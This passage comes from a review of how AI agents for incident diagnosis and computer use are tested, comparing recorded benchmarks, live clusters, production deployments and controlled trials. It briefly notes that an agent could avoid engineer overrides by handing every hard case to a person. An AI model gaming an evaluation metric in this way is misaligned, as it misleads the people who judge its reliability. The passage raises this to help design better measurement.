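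5. If the check succeeds, a program runs 12 diagnostic tools on the broken cluster and stores their replies.

The check matters because Kubernetes is built to work around faults. A plan might close one machine to new pods so that a pod has nowhere to run, but Kubernetes places the pod on another machine. Of 800 candidate plans, 46 never produced a stable, diagnosable failure, which left the 754 cases.

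The 12 tools list and describe Kubernetes objects, return logs, configuration files, alerts and source code, map which services depend on which, and test whether a service accepts connections. The program runs them for the objects, services, machines and source files in each case. The resulting snapshot holds an average of 599 replies in only 3.46 mebibytes for OnlineBoutique, and 1,708 replies in 8.75 mebibytes for TrainTicket. During a test, the agent calls the tools as it would on a live cluster, and the harness looks up the stored reply. The harness treats equivalent requests as the same even if they are worded differently.

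This partly addresses the complaint that a dataset can't show the result of a probe nobody tried, because the program runs many probes in advance, including connection tests. It still can't cover everything, and an agent that asks for something outside the recording gets an error or an empty result. An empty result is ambiguous, because it can also be real evidence. A service with no working pods behind it has an empty list of endpoints, for example, and Wang and colleagues themselves criticize agents for overlooking such signs. The agent may not be able to tell whether there was nothing to find or the result was never recorded.

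The agent's tools are also more limited than an engineer's. None returns traces of individual requests, and the agent sees metrics only through alerts that fire when a value crosses a threshold, so it can't query metrics itself. Codex solved the cart failure described at the start by reading traces, but with these tools it would have had to work from logs and configuration.

### Checking the evidence behind a diagnosis

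Because the recording is finite, Wang and colleagues can list every stored reply that reveals a given fact. They use these lists to score the agent's investigation as well as its answer. For each case, annotators build an evidence graph that records which facts would establish the cause, which can substitute for others, and which should come first.

One example concerns OnlineBoutique's currency service. In Kubernetes, an object called a Service passes traffic to whichever pods carry the labels in its selector. The injected fault makes the selector ask for a label that the pods lack, so traffic goes nowhere. The graph contains four facts:

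- M₁: the Service has no endpoints.
- M₂: its selector requires the labels `app=currencyservice` and `env=production`.
- M₃: the pods have no `env=production` label.
- M₄: the application's configuration file shows both the selector and the pods' labels.

The evidence is complete when M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)] is true. This means the agent must see that the Service has no endpoints. It must also see the mismatch, either in the configuration file or by looking at the selector and the labels separately, in any order. Extra queries don't count against it here.

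An agent can also get partial credit. Scoring averages the facts joined by "and" and takes the higher score where there are alternatives. Suppose an agent finds M₁ and M₂, reports a selector mismatch and stops. The pair (M₂ ∧ M₃) scores 0.5, which is higher than the 0 for M₄, so the whole graph scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The diagnosis is right, but the evidence is incomplete because the agent never looked at the pods' labels.

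Two practitioners reviewed every graph, and a third settled their disagreements. This review changed 9.4% of the graphs. The next table gives the results for the eleven models, all running in the same simple harness with at most 20 steps. A correct diagnosis names both the faulty component and the type of fault.

| Model | Correct diagnosis, OnlineBoutique | Correct diagnosis, TrainTicket | Complete evidence, OnlineBoutique |
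|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 53% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 63% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 68% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 42% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59% | 64% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 25% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 26% | 19% |

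None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the gap between the columns is more interesting than the scores themselves. GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of cases correctly on each system, but it lacked complete evidence for nearly half of its correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique (33.1% of all cases) and more than two fifths on TrainTicket (29.4% of all cases). In 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases, by contrast, Qwen3-14B collected all the evidence it needed and still gave the wrong answer.

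Wang and colleagues checked whether some graphs were incomplete only because the annotators had missed a legitimate route. They read 100 investigations, from three of the models, that reached the right answer with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent saw a telling log line or event and stopped without checking what had caused it. In 22, it guessed from evidence that also fitted other faults. In the other 5, the agent established the cause by a route missing from the graph.

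Whether the 73 are failures depends on what the diagnosis is for. In one case, an agent saw that the shipping service had no endpoints and that its selector matched pods labelled `shipping_service`. It reported a mismatch without checking the pods, whose label was `shippingservice`. An experienced engineer might make the same guess. But the agent would have seen the same two things if the pods had also carried the odd spelling and failed for some other reason. In that case, an agent with permission to edit the selector would have broken it. Wang and colleagues defend their strict standard on these grounds, saying that someone should verify the faulty setting before changing it.

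Their setup also makes guessing easier than it would be at work, because the agent receives a list of the permitted components and fault types, which an engineer wouldn't have. In another case, the typical slow request to the product catalogue went from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent answered "artificial delay" without opening the source code, where someone had inserted a three-second pause. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace errors in data, notes that OpenRCA's successor also found that many correct answers were unsupported, so the pattern isn't limited to one set of graphs.

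Accuracy also fell sharply on TrainTicket's hardest faults. GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, and the best model diagnosed only 29% of those. Wang and colleagues created the hard cases with a chaos engineering tool that slows or overloads parts of the system while every pod looks healthy. On a live cluster, an agent could send requests between services and time them, but the recording leaves it with alerts, most of them from services that were affected by the fault but didn't cause it. The annotators confirmed that the snapshots contain the required facts, so the cases are solvable in principle, but the scores may partly reflect how few ways the agent had to investigate.

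The benefit of replay is clearest in an experiment where researchers kept GLM-5.1 as the model and changed only the harness, the software around it. On TrainTicket, the simple harness diagnosed 55% of cases correctly and gathered complete evidence in 38%. OpenAI's Codex, using the same model and the same limit of 50 diagnostic calls, reached 67% and 81%. Both received the same stored replies, so milder failures can't explain Codex's better results. But replay doesn't remove the model's own randomness, so testers still need to repeat the runs.

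### ITBench-AA

*ITBench-AA* (2026), from IBM and the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a recorded version of part of the live benchmark ITBench. It has 59 SRE tasks, 19 of them unpublished so that developers can't train on them. The agent gets a command shell and a folder of files holding an incident's alerts, events, traces, metrics, logs and service map, although the two organisations describe the tasks as diagnosing live systems. This format is closer to OpenRCA's than to Cloud-OpsBench's. Every model runs in the same harness, with up to 100 turns and three attempts per task.

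In a published example, customers see failures in a shop's front end. The alerts give the time of the incident, and the traces and logs narrow the problem to front-end traffic. The Kubernetes configuration files include a network policy (a rule about which connections are allowed) that blocks every port on the front end. The agent has to name that policy.

An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. If it names them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so naming the network policy and one service that wasn't at fault earns 0.5. This scoring works against models that keep investigating. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at a cost of $5.38 per task, and Qwen3.7 Max came third with 42%. Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, scored 37% at $0.14 per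 task.

Some of the extra causes that agents named were the chaos tools that had produced the failure. ITBench-AA counts these as mistakes, but an agent that names the chaos tool has understood the situation better than one that stops at the affected service. Clark and colleagues object that such tools leave nothing to repair, but this objection doesn't apply to a recording. The recorded files do still contain traces of the tool, and agents have to ignore those traces to be marked correct.

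By late November 2026, scores on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page had risen by about nine points. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. So this recorded test still separates the best models, whereas SREGym-Lite, the small live set, no longer does. Different models also seem to do best on the two tests. On SREGym-Lite, the best agents did better with GPT-6 Astra than Codex did with GPT-5.6 Sol. On ITBench-AA, GPT-6 Astra isn't in the top three, although it averages the fewest turns of any model (12.9). We can't attribute this difference to replay, because the faults, harnesses and scoring rules also differ.

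### Replay for other tools

The same reasoning applies to agents that use ordinary online tools, because live answers change. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) let an agent pursue goals on 121 live MCP servers and recorded the successful attempts. When they later replayed 246 of these recordings against the same servers, only 33% of the 938 calls that went through had the same effect as before. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different, and only 0.4% failed because a server had changed its format or lost its data.

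The rate also varied by subject. Tools for software developers gave the same results 90% of the time, compared with 19% to 25% for tools that search scholarly and government sources. A model's score in live testing would therefore depend on both the date and the mix of topics. This is much firmer evidence of variation than Wang and colleagues offer for clusters, but it concerns data changing over time rather than one fault unfolding in two ways.

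Kamiński and colleagues turn each recording into a task by listing the effects that a solution must produce, such as a call to one of several interchangeable tools or a particular value in a reply. The agent under test then works against the recording. It may make extra calls, and it may take two steps in either order if the order doesn't matter. But a call with no close match in the recording returns an error, and an entirely new route to the goal fails even if it would have worked. The researchers openly accept this limitation in order to give every model the same conditions.

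They ran 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts passed. The best model, Qwen3.7 Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks, and 31% were not solved by any model. These scores are probably too low. Human annotators who reviewed one strong model's results accepted about 95% of the automatic grader's passes but agreed with the grader in only 74% of cases overall. Since that model passed 48.5% of the tasks, the annotators must have disputed nearly half of its failures. In some of those, the model may have taken a valid approach that the recording didn't support, and in others it may have used a suitable tool that was missing from the list.

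*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes both live and replayed runs. The suite covers web tasks, software repairs and small browser exercises, and it attaches a record to every run showing whether it was live or replayed and what the replay preserves. Replays preserve only summary statistics for the browser exercises, the recorded sequence of events with a fixed grader for web tasks, and a snapshot of the code and its tests for software repairs. Readers can therefore see that two "replayed" results may not be equally repeatable.

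Replay appeals to researchers because it is fast. In one set of timings, web tasks took an average of 7 seconds live and 6.45 milliseconds replayed. The replay figure is too short to include the time a model takes to respond, so replay saves less time in tests of real agents than these figures suggest.

They also found that the better of two controllers for managing a batch of web runs depended on the setting. The first controller discards invalid results, and the second starts fewer runs at once when the grader falls behind. In the clean setting, which they build on replayable tasks, the first scored 0.052 on a measure of reward earned over time and the second scored 0.045. On live websites under moderate load, the first scored 0.035 and the second 0.045. The order reversed in all 12 combinations of serving software, random seed and budget that they tested. The comparison covered only two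 controllers and no agents, and the live setting added load as well as being live. Still, the result suggests that a ranking made under clean conditions may not hold elsewhere.

### What a recording cannot test

The main objection to replay is that the agent's actions have no effect, so a recording can't test mitigation. DynamicMCPBench partly addresses this. About 12% of its tasks involve changing something, and the grader checks whether the agent made the required call. That is a reasonable test for a calendar entry, but for a cluster it leaves out what matters most: whether the change worked and what else it disturbed.

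Wang and colleagues reply that they test only "interactive investigation over preserved, runtime-verified incident evidence", not repairs. For now, they include only one fault per case. They also exclude failures that an agent can diagnose only from a long history or from events after the recording ends. That rules out failures like SREGym's retry storm, because a recording that ended as soon as the symptoms appeared would not show the overload continuing after its trigger was gone.

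The narrower claim is fair, and investigation is the whole job for agents that may only read and advise. But a good score on a recording is weak evidence that a company should let an agent make changes, because agents on SREGym often succeeded at diagnosis or repair but not both.

The reply also depends on root cause analysis being what Wang and colleagues call a read-only task, in which agents query a system without altering it. Supporters of live testing reject this premise. Agents mostly work this way, but Codex also started temporary containers on SREGym's clusters to run its own network tests.

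Other researchers have tried to make live tests more repeatable. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a running application while faults keep arriving, and uses a random seed to guarantee the same sequence of faults in every run. But the same fault can still unfold differently, as Wang and colleagues point out. The differences may grow during a long run, because an agent that repairs the first fault badly faces the second in a weaker system.

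It is uncertain how much this variation matters, and none of the experiments in *Cloud-OpsBench* measures it. The best hint is that the Jev pipeline, which follows a fixed procedure, never had mixed results across its five attempts at the same SREGym fault. If the researchers staged the fault again for each attempt, the differences between runs never changed the outcome. But most of these faults leave clear marks in the cluster's configuration, so they probably vary little between runs. Slow networks and overloaded machines are more likely to vary as Wang and colleagues fear.

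One experiment could settle most of the dispute, and Wang and colleagues could already run it because they keep the verified plan for every fault. Each agent would diagnose the same faults several times on live clusters and several times from recordings. One set of live runs would limit the agents to the 12 recorded tools, and another would give them a full command shell. Comparing the recordings with the restricted live runs would show how freezing the system affects the agents' ranking. Comparing the two live sets would show how much worse the agents do with fewer ways to inspect the system.

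Live rankings won't agree perfectly even with each other, so it is fair to expect a ranking from recordings to match a live one only about as well as two live ones match. If recordings meet that standard for configuration faults but not for slow or overloaded systems, testers could use recordings for the first group and keep their clusters for the second.

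## The case for judging agents by their work in production

Live tests and recordings usually start from a staged failure in a demonstration application with no real customers. Some engineers who use agents at work object that this leaves out much of what makes incidents hard. A real service has years of undocumented decisions behind it, more telemetry than anyone can read, and failures that nobody planned. These engineers think agents should be judged by how well they help with real incidents under supervision by engineers.

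In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk published in August 2026, Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie describes using Claude, his employer's model, to help keep Claude running. He objects that some benchmarks test whether a model can solve "pre-packaged problems", but "actual incidents are not well-formatted problems". He doesn't think Claude can replace the engineer on call, and his two main examples show why he both uses it and distrusts it.

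On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. It queried the last hour of errors, found a crash in the code that processes images, and looked at who was triggering it. About 200 accounts had all started that night to send exactly 22 images per request. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts, and the rest had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a software bug and would not have contacted the account abuse team.

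A benchmark might well have marked this investigation down, because the reference answer would probably have been the crash in the image code. ITBench-AA, for example, penalises answers that list extra causes.

Claude did badly in the second example. Its servers cache intermediate results from each prompt so that they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every word they generate. If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude kept mistaking this for a surge in traffic and recommending more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about lost caches to its standing instructions, but he expects it to confuse correlation with cause in situations the note doesn't cover.

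A tester could stage a lost cache, much as SREGym stages a retry storm, but someone has to encounter that failure in a real service first. Local knowledge is harder to reproduce in a test. Palcuie had written Claude a guide to the path a request takes through Anthropic's systems, and a company-wide file explained the main database tables, but Claude still couldn't know, for example, why a team had never tested switching to its backup database. A score from a demonstration shop doesn't measure how well an agent uses such notes, or how well it copes when they don't cover the problem.

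### How the Kiro team supervises its agent

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes an agent that triages alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, by working out whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. The agent runs on Kiro's own command-line tool, so the paper is also a company's account of its own product.

Each alarm opens a ticket, and a dispatcher program starts a new agent session for it. The agent sees an index of 107 playbooks and opens the one that fits. It then queries logs, deployment records and other sources through MCP servers, using read-only credentials for the company's cloud accounts. When a judgment is ambiguous, the system puts the same question to models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Finally, the agent posts its findings on the ticket and links each claim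 to the query behind it.

The agent can also draft code fixes and changes to alarm thresholds, but a person has to review them. It is not allowed to close a ticket or change the ticket's severity. The team runs about 250 investigations a month, and the median investigation takes 13.6 minutes.

An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It narrowed the cause to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and left the engineer to decide what to do next. This answer would probably have failed a benchmark that requires a single root cause, but it saved the engineer most of the work. In another case, the agent matched every error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% came from two isolated groups of servers. Somarouthu says an engineer could have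 done this too, but not during an incident on a weekend night.

The team built trust in the agent by checking the linked evidence, reviewing how the agent had ruled out other explanations, and correcting it. The system stores each correction and includes it in every later session. Somarouthu counts hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs, but this isn't an error rate, because unnoticed mistakes go uncorrected and one stored correction may stand for many earlier errors. The corrections can also be wrong. Somarouthu admits that the program collecting them once accepted whatever text was pending, and a false correction would mislead every later session.

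The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls. This supports Wang and colleagues' case for replay, since it suggests that a recording could test much of what such an agent does. But the figure also reflects the team's rules, because an agent with read-only credentials can't do much else. A team that let its agent restart services might see a different share.

### What a team can measure

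Somarouthu does not report how often the agent's diagnoses were right or how long engineers took without it. Both are hard to establish in production, where nobody injected the fault and so nobody knows its cause in advance.

Comparing the agent's diagnosis with the engineer's later conclusion is an obvious but imperfect substitute. Engineers can be wrong, and some stop investigating once a restart has ended the problem. Palcuie also argues that serious incidents have several contributing causes, so two sound accounts of the same incident may emphasise different ones.

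The agent's conclusion may also influence the engineer's. Palcuie says that a new colleague who read Claude's explanation of the lost cache would immediately believe it. Suppose an agent is right in 60 of 100 incidents, and engineers accept all of its right answers and half of its 40 wrong ones. The records will then show agreement in 80 incidents, which makes the agent look much more accurate than it is.

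Counting how often engineers override the agent, by rejecting or changing its answer, has the same weakness. Few overrides may mean that the agent is good or that tired engineers approve whatever it writes. An agent can also avoid overrides by handing every hard case to a person. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how many incidents an agent could have attempted and how many it did attempt.

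Time is easier to record, but it varies for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed a team of eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services through 232 tickets over 17 weeks. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 commented on each ticket, usually within a minute. In the first phase, the average time to resolve an automatic alarm fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 days in the eighth. In the second phase, it jumped from about 1 day in one week to 8.8 days in the next.

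Alarm tickets took an average of about 4.2 days to resolve in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, so the early improvement didn't last. The agent worked on every ticket, so there was no comparison group to show whether it helped. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that many outside factors affect resolution time and wish they had measured time to diagnosis instead. That would have excluded the days a ticket spends waiting for a repair, but a fast wrong diagnosis would still have counted as an improvement.

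Running the agent in shadow mode avoids some of these problems. The agent investigates live incidents alongside the engineers but can't change anything, and it can't influence their answer if they reach it before seeing the agent's. The two answers can then be compared fairly, though the engineers' may be wrong. Shadow mode can't test repairs, and it can't show whether the agent's help makes engineers faster, because they work without it.

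Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems that use language models and found evidence from deployment or user studies for 12. Most of it concerned advice or investigation, and it showed that people used the systems but not that incidents ended sooner. Only two of the 22, Stratus and Nissist, could change a running service by themselves. Stratus's developers had tested it on interactive benchmarks, and 20 on-call engineers had tried Nissist on five incidents. Neither had a controlled comparison of results in production. The only such comparison in the survey came from Narya, an older system without a language model that predicts failures and takes one of a few preventive actions. Its developers measured the results over 15 months.

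### Controlled trials in neighbouring fields

Companies can run controlled trials of agents during ordinary work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days in August 2024, only workers in the treatment group had an agent, which handled suitable chats under their supervision. Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the day after the trial ended. An operations team would find such a trial harder to run, because it sees far fewer cases and those cases have less in common.

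Two trials from Microsoft, both of the company's own products, come closer to infrastructure work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that helps security analysts sort suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent caught up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also didn't simply approve the agent's verdicts when it called an email malicious. This is encouraging if the worry is that engineers will defer to an agent, but researchers can check whether an email is malicious, and many incidents have no right answer that they can check.

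In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) randomly assigned 162 administrators to manage rules about who can sign in to company systems, with or without an agent. The agent raised accuracy by 48% and cut task time by 43%. The trial measures how much the agent helps people, but the administrators worked on set tasks in a realistic environment, without the surprises of a real incident.

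### Building tests from deployed sessions

A compromise is to turn people's real requests to agents into repeatable tests. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *REALCLAWBENCH* with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that edits files and runs commands for developers. They started with 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used the agent's tools in their normal work.

A raw session makes a poor test because it may contain private data or refer to files and conversations that a new agent can't see. Suppose an employee asked the agent to "fix the export like last time". The researchers would have to rebuild the folder as it was before the agent began, replace anything private, and rewrite the request so it makes sense on its own without giving away the solution. They would then write a verifier that checks, for instance, that the exported file exists and has the right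 columns. They rejected tasks that depended on taste or that they couldn't reconstruct.

The final benchmark has 281 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 14 models, solving 65.8% on average and 75.1% at least once in three attempts. The researchers applied the same process to 11,638 later sessions and got another 34 tasks, so they can keep the test up to date as people's requests change.

Lv and colleagues compared the benchmark with the original sessions on the mix of task types, number of user messages, available tools and tool calls. The differences were small, at most 0.045 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). But two sets of tasks can match on all of these and still differ in difficulty. Only 5,260 of the 40,713 sessions left after basic cleaning were good enough and could be scored by a program. The other 87% may have included a disproportionate share of the vague or messy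 requests that make real work hard.

This loss would be worse for infrastructure. Lv and colleagues say that their process tends to drop or simplify tasks that need private services, credentials, graphical screens or unstable outside resources. An incident on a payment system may need all of them. Datadog's internal test keeps more of the original setting, but it uses archived telemetry, so it has the same limits as any recording.

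### Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Few studies have compared agents' benchmark rankings with their results in use. The most direct is *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), which reports randomised tests on the coding agent OpenHands, with 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. The platform assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent and asked users to rate its work.

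GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users rated it nearly 8% lower and preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven corresponding task types. Conversations with GPT-5 also had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code uploads, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that people were giving up on it. A company that relied on the benchmarks would have chosen the model its users liked less.

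It is less clear whether larger benchmark gains bring larger gains in user ratings. When Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 across the seven task types, the two gains correlated at 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report a weak negative correlation, −0.11 in one place and −0.18 in another, but the seven pairs of numbers they print give about +0.3. Seven points are too few to settle the question. Users also rated only about 5% of interactions, and a satisfied user may have received faulty code.

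*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks should rank agents by predictive validity, meaning how well an agent's rank on known tasks predicts its rank on new ones. Its main evidence is an industrial maintenance contest with 149 teams, which compared public scores with scores on hidden tasks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and −0.13 for carrying out the work, across 13 teams. With so few teams, the true value for carrying out the work could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

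Patel and colleagues conclude that overall scores don't predict what an operator would see in deployment. The contest can't support this, because its hidden tasks were also benchmark tasks. They acknowledge in their limitations that they have no data linking rankings to overrides, false alarms or fewer incidents. A study they review better supports Palcuie's complaint about clean prompts. On a test of predicting equipment failures, success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when researchers replaced precise questions with the kind of vague ones an operator might ask.

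### A trial that would settle the question

No study reviewed here compares how agents rank on a test such as SREGym or Cloud-OpsBench with how they rank on real incidents. A company could make this comparison in shadow mode, where agents investigate live incidents but nobody sees their answers during the incident. Agents that only read don't normally disturb the system or one another, so a dozen could investigate the same incident at once. Engineers who hadn't worked on the incident would later judge the diagnoses without knowing which agent wrote which. Comparing the resulting ranking with the benchmark rankings would show whether live benchmarks or recorded ones better predict how well agents diagnose incidents at that company. Several companies would have to repeat the trial before anyone could generalise.

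Finding out whether an agent helps engineers requires a second trial, which would randomly assign incidents to two groups. Engineers would see the agent's diagnosis immediately in one group and, for safety, after half an hour in the other. Suppose they find the right cause within that half hour in 60% of incidents without the diagnosis and 70% with it. The trial would need about 720 incidents, split evenly between the groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 250 investigations a month, the Kiro team would reach that total in about three months, while D'Antonio and Xie's team would need a year. Both would need longer if many tickets came from the same incident.

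Repairs are riskier to test this way, because a bad one harms customers and sometimes outsiders. Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for AI agents at Amazon Web Services, argues that agents should first try their ideas in a sandbox, a controlled environment where failure is safe (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*). Zhao and colleagues likewise put sandboxes and shadow mode before any change to production. After that, a company could allow one reversible action, such as rolling back a release. The agent would go ahead in a random half of the cases where it proposes this action, and an engineer would decide in the other half. Comparing recovery times and side effects would show whether the agent should have that permission, but not whether it should have others.

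## Whether agents that use a screen should be tested on live websites or controlled copies

Computer-use agents often work in software that the tester doesn't own. SREGym resets its demonstration applications before each attempt and inspects them afterwards, but researchers can't do either with a bank's or travel site's database. Testers therefore have to use the live website as it is or build a copy they control.

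### How a test on a screen runs

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) illustrates such a test with a small spreadsheet of office supplies. The agent must fill in the June total in cell C5 and save the file. It receives a screenshot of Excel's web version, clicks the cell by giving the coordinates (210, 237), types 200 and presses Enter. It can ask for a new screenshot to see what its actions did. The agent ends the task itself by calling a tool. A program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

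OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop work, runs each task inside a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task starts from a snapshot of the machine, with certain files open and the windows in certain places. The agent sends mouse and keyboard actions until it completes the task, an application crashes or it runs out of steps. A script then checks the final state of the machine. Restoring the snapshot gives the next agent the same starting point.

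### The case for live sites and the case for copies

WebArena (2023) had agents work on self-hosted websites, including a shop and a forum, where they could buy and post without affecting anyone and a program could check the result. OSWorld (2024) used virtual machines because office work moves between desktop programs as well as web pages. WebVoyager (2024) and Online-Mind2Web (2025) tested agents on live websites so that they would meet the pages people actually use. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Online-Mind2Web as evidence that much of the reported progress disappears outside controlled offline settings. This evidence counts more against recordings than against working copies, because Online-Mind2Web's predecessor, Mind2Web, scored agents on recorded demonstrations.

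On a live site, the same click can have different results depending on whether the user is logged in, what they did earlier in the session and what other people are changing. Like a mocked tool, a controlled copy includes only the behavior its builder foresaw. Shi and colleagues say that self-hosted test sites often have simpler page logic and fewer rules than real business software. The pages and tasks in a public copy also stay the same for years, so developers can train on them, and an agent may do well in WebArena's shop without being good at shopping elsewhere.

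The first argument for controlled copies is that live websites change. A task might ask for the cheapest flight from Boston to Denver on 3 May. The right answer changes by the hour, and after 3 May nobody can do the task. The airline may also redesign its search form, or block the agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. If 2% of a benchmark's working tasks broke each month, about 78% would still work after a year. An agent that once scored 80% would then score about 63% without having changed.

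Live websites cause other problems besides drift. A tester who can't query the site's database has to judge a booking from screenshots or the agent's own account. The agent also can't safely finish many tasks, because any order it completes is real and a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part. An agent that can search the web may also find the benchmark's published answers.

### An audit of failed runs

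*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how often some of these problems produce a wrong score. It treats a score as the product of four stages. First, someone constructs the task, which may be impossible or out of date. The harness then records what the agent did, but may omit a screenshot needed to judge the result. A checker scores the result and may reject a good answer that its author didn't foresee. Finally, a report reduces the results to a success rate, which hides why agents failed.

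The researchers audited 150 published runs, from July 2026 or earlier, that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to check whether the agent had really failed. Two language models read every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of them the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken.

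| Benchmark | Where agents work | Failures audited | Checker wrong | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Self-hosted websites, with tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| OSWorld | Virtual machines | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow, a commercial business platform | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | The live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

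In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent searching for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

For both WebArena and AssistantBench, 5 in 23 verdicts were wrong. WebArena's copied sites kept the tasks working, but its checker rejected good answers, while AssistantBench's tasks broke because they relied on the live web. This favours copies, because a tester can fix a checker once, whereas a live site may break a task again. However, the true rate of wrong verdicts for either benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%.

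The overall estimate of how many verdicts are wrong also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, estimates from the two models and two human groups ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Dong and colleagues sampled only runs marked as failures, so they couldn't measure how often a checker passes bad work, and their audit doesn't show that published scores are too low overall.

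Failures caused by defects in the benchmark matter more as agents improve. If 5 tasks in 100 are broken, they account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half of the failures of one that scores 90%.

The most common mistake among the 122 genuine failures, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent on WorkArena clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". An agent can make this mistake as easily on a plain copy as on a live site. Wrong clicks and other errors in carrying out a sound plan caused only 13.9% of the failures. However, 106 of the 122 runs came from controlled systems, so any difficulty found mainly on the open web would be underrepresented in the sample.

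### Making a copy change during the task

Controlled copies can change during a test. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplace applications whose records change while the agent works, so the tester knows exactly what changed and when.

In one task, an agent has to book a clinic appointment that fits the user's mail and calendar. The booking portal first shows the agent where a session will take place. When the agent opens the booking form, the portal changes the session's location without notice. The agent can see the new location only by going back to the page that listed the session. To succeed, it must make a booking that is correct given the new location.

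The researchers write such a change as ρ = (δ, τ, c, g). Here δ is the edit to the stored location, and τ is the trigger, which is the first request for the booking form after the portal has served the old location. c determines what the agent can learn about the change, and g is a guard that stops the change from happening twice. If the location changed before the agent had seen the old one, the agent would have no outdated information, and its run would test something else.

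Claude Opus 5 attempted 16 such tasks under each of three conditions. It succeeded in none when the confirmation page gave no extra information, in 2 when the page reminded it to check the source and supplied a link, and in 15 when the page showed the current location. The model could use the new location when it was shown, but it almost never went back to look for it, even after a reminder. The result also reflects the portal's design, since a careful person might also trust a location they had read a minute earlier.

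The second task shows that the lapse isn't general. An agent has to approve an insurance claim for the claim minus the deductible or the policy's current limit, whichever is smaller. For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, it should approve $800 if the limit is $1,000, but $600 if the limit drops to $600 while it is working. Opus 5 checked the policy again without help and was right in all 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 1 of 10, and in 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. This gain was no longer significant after correction for all the tests run.

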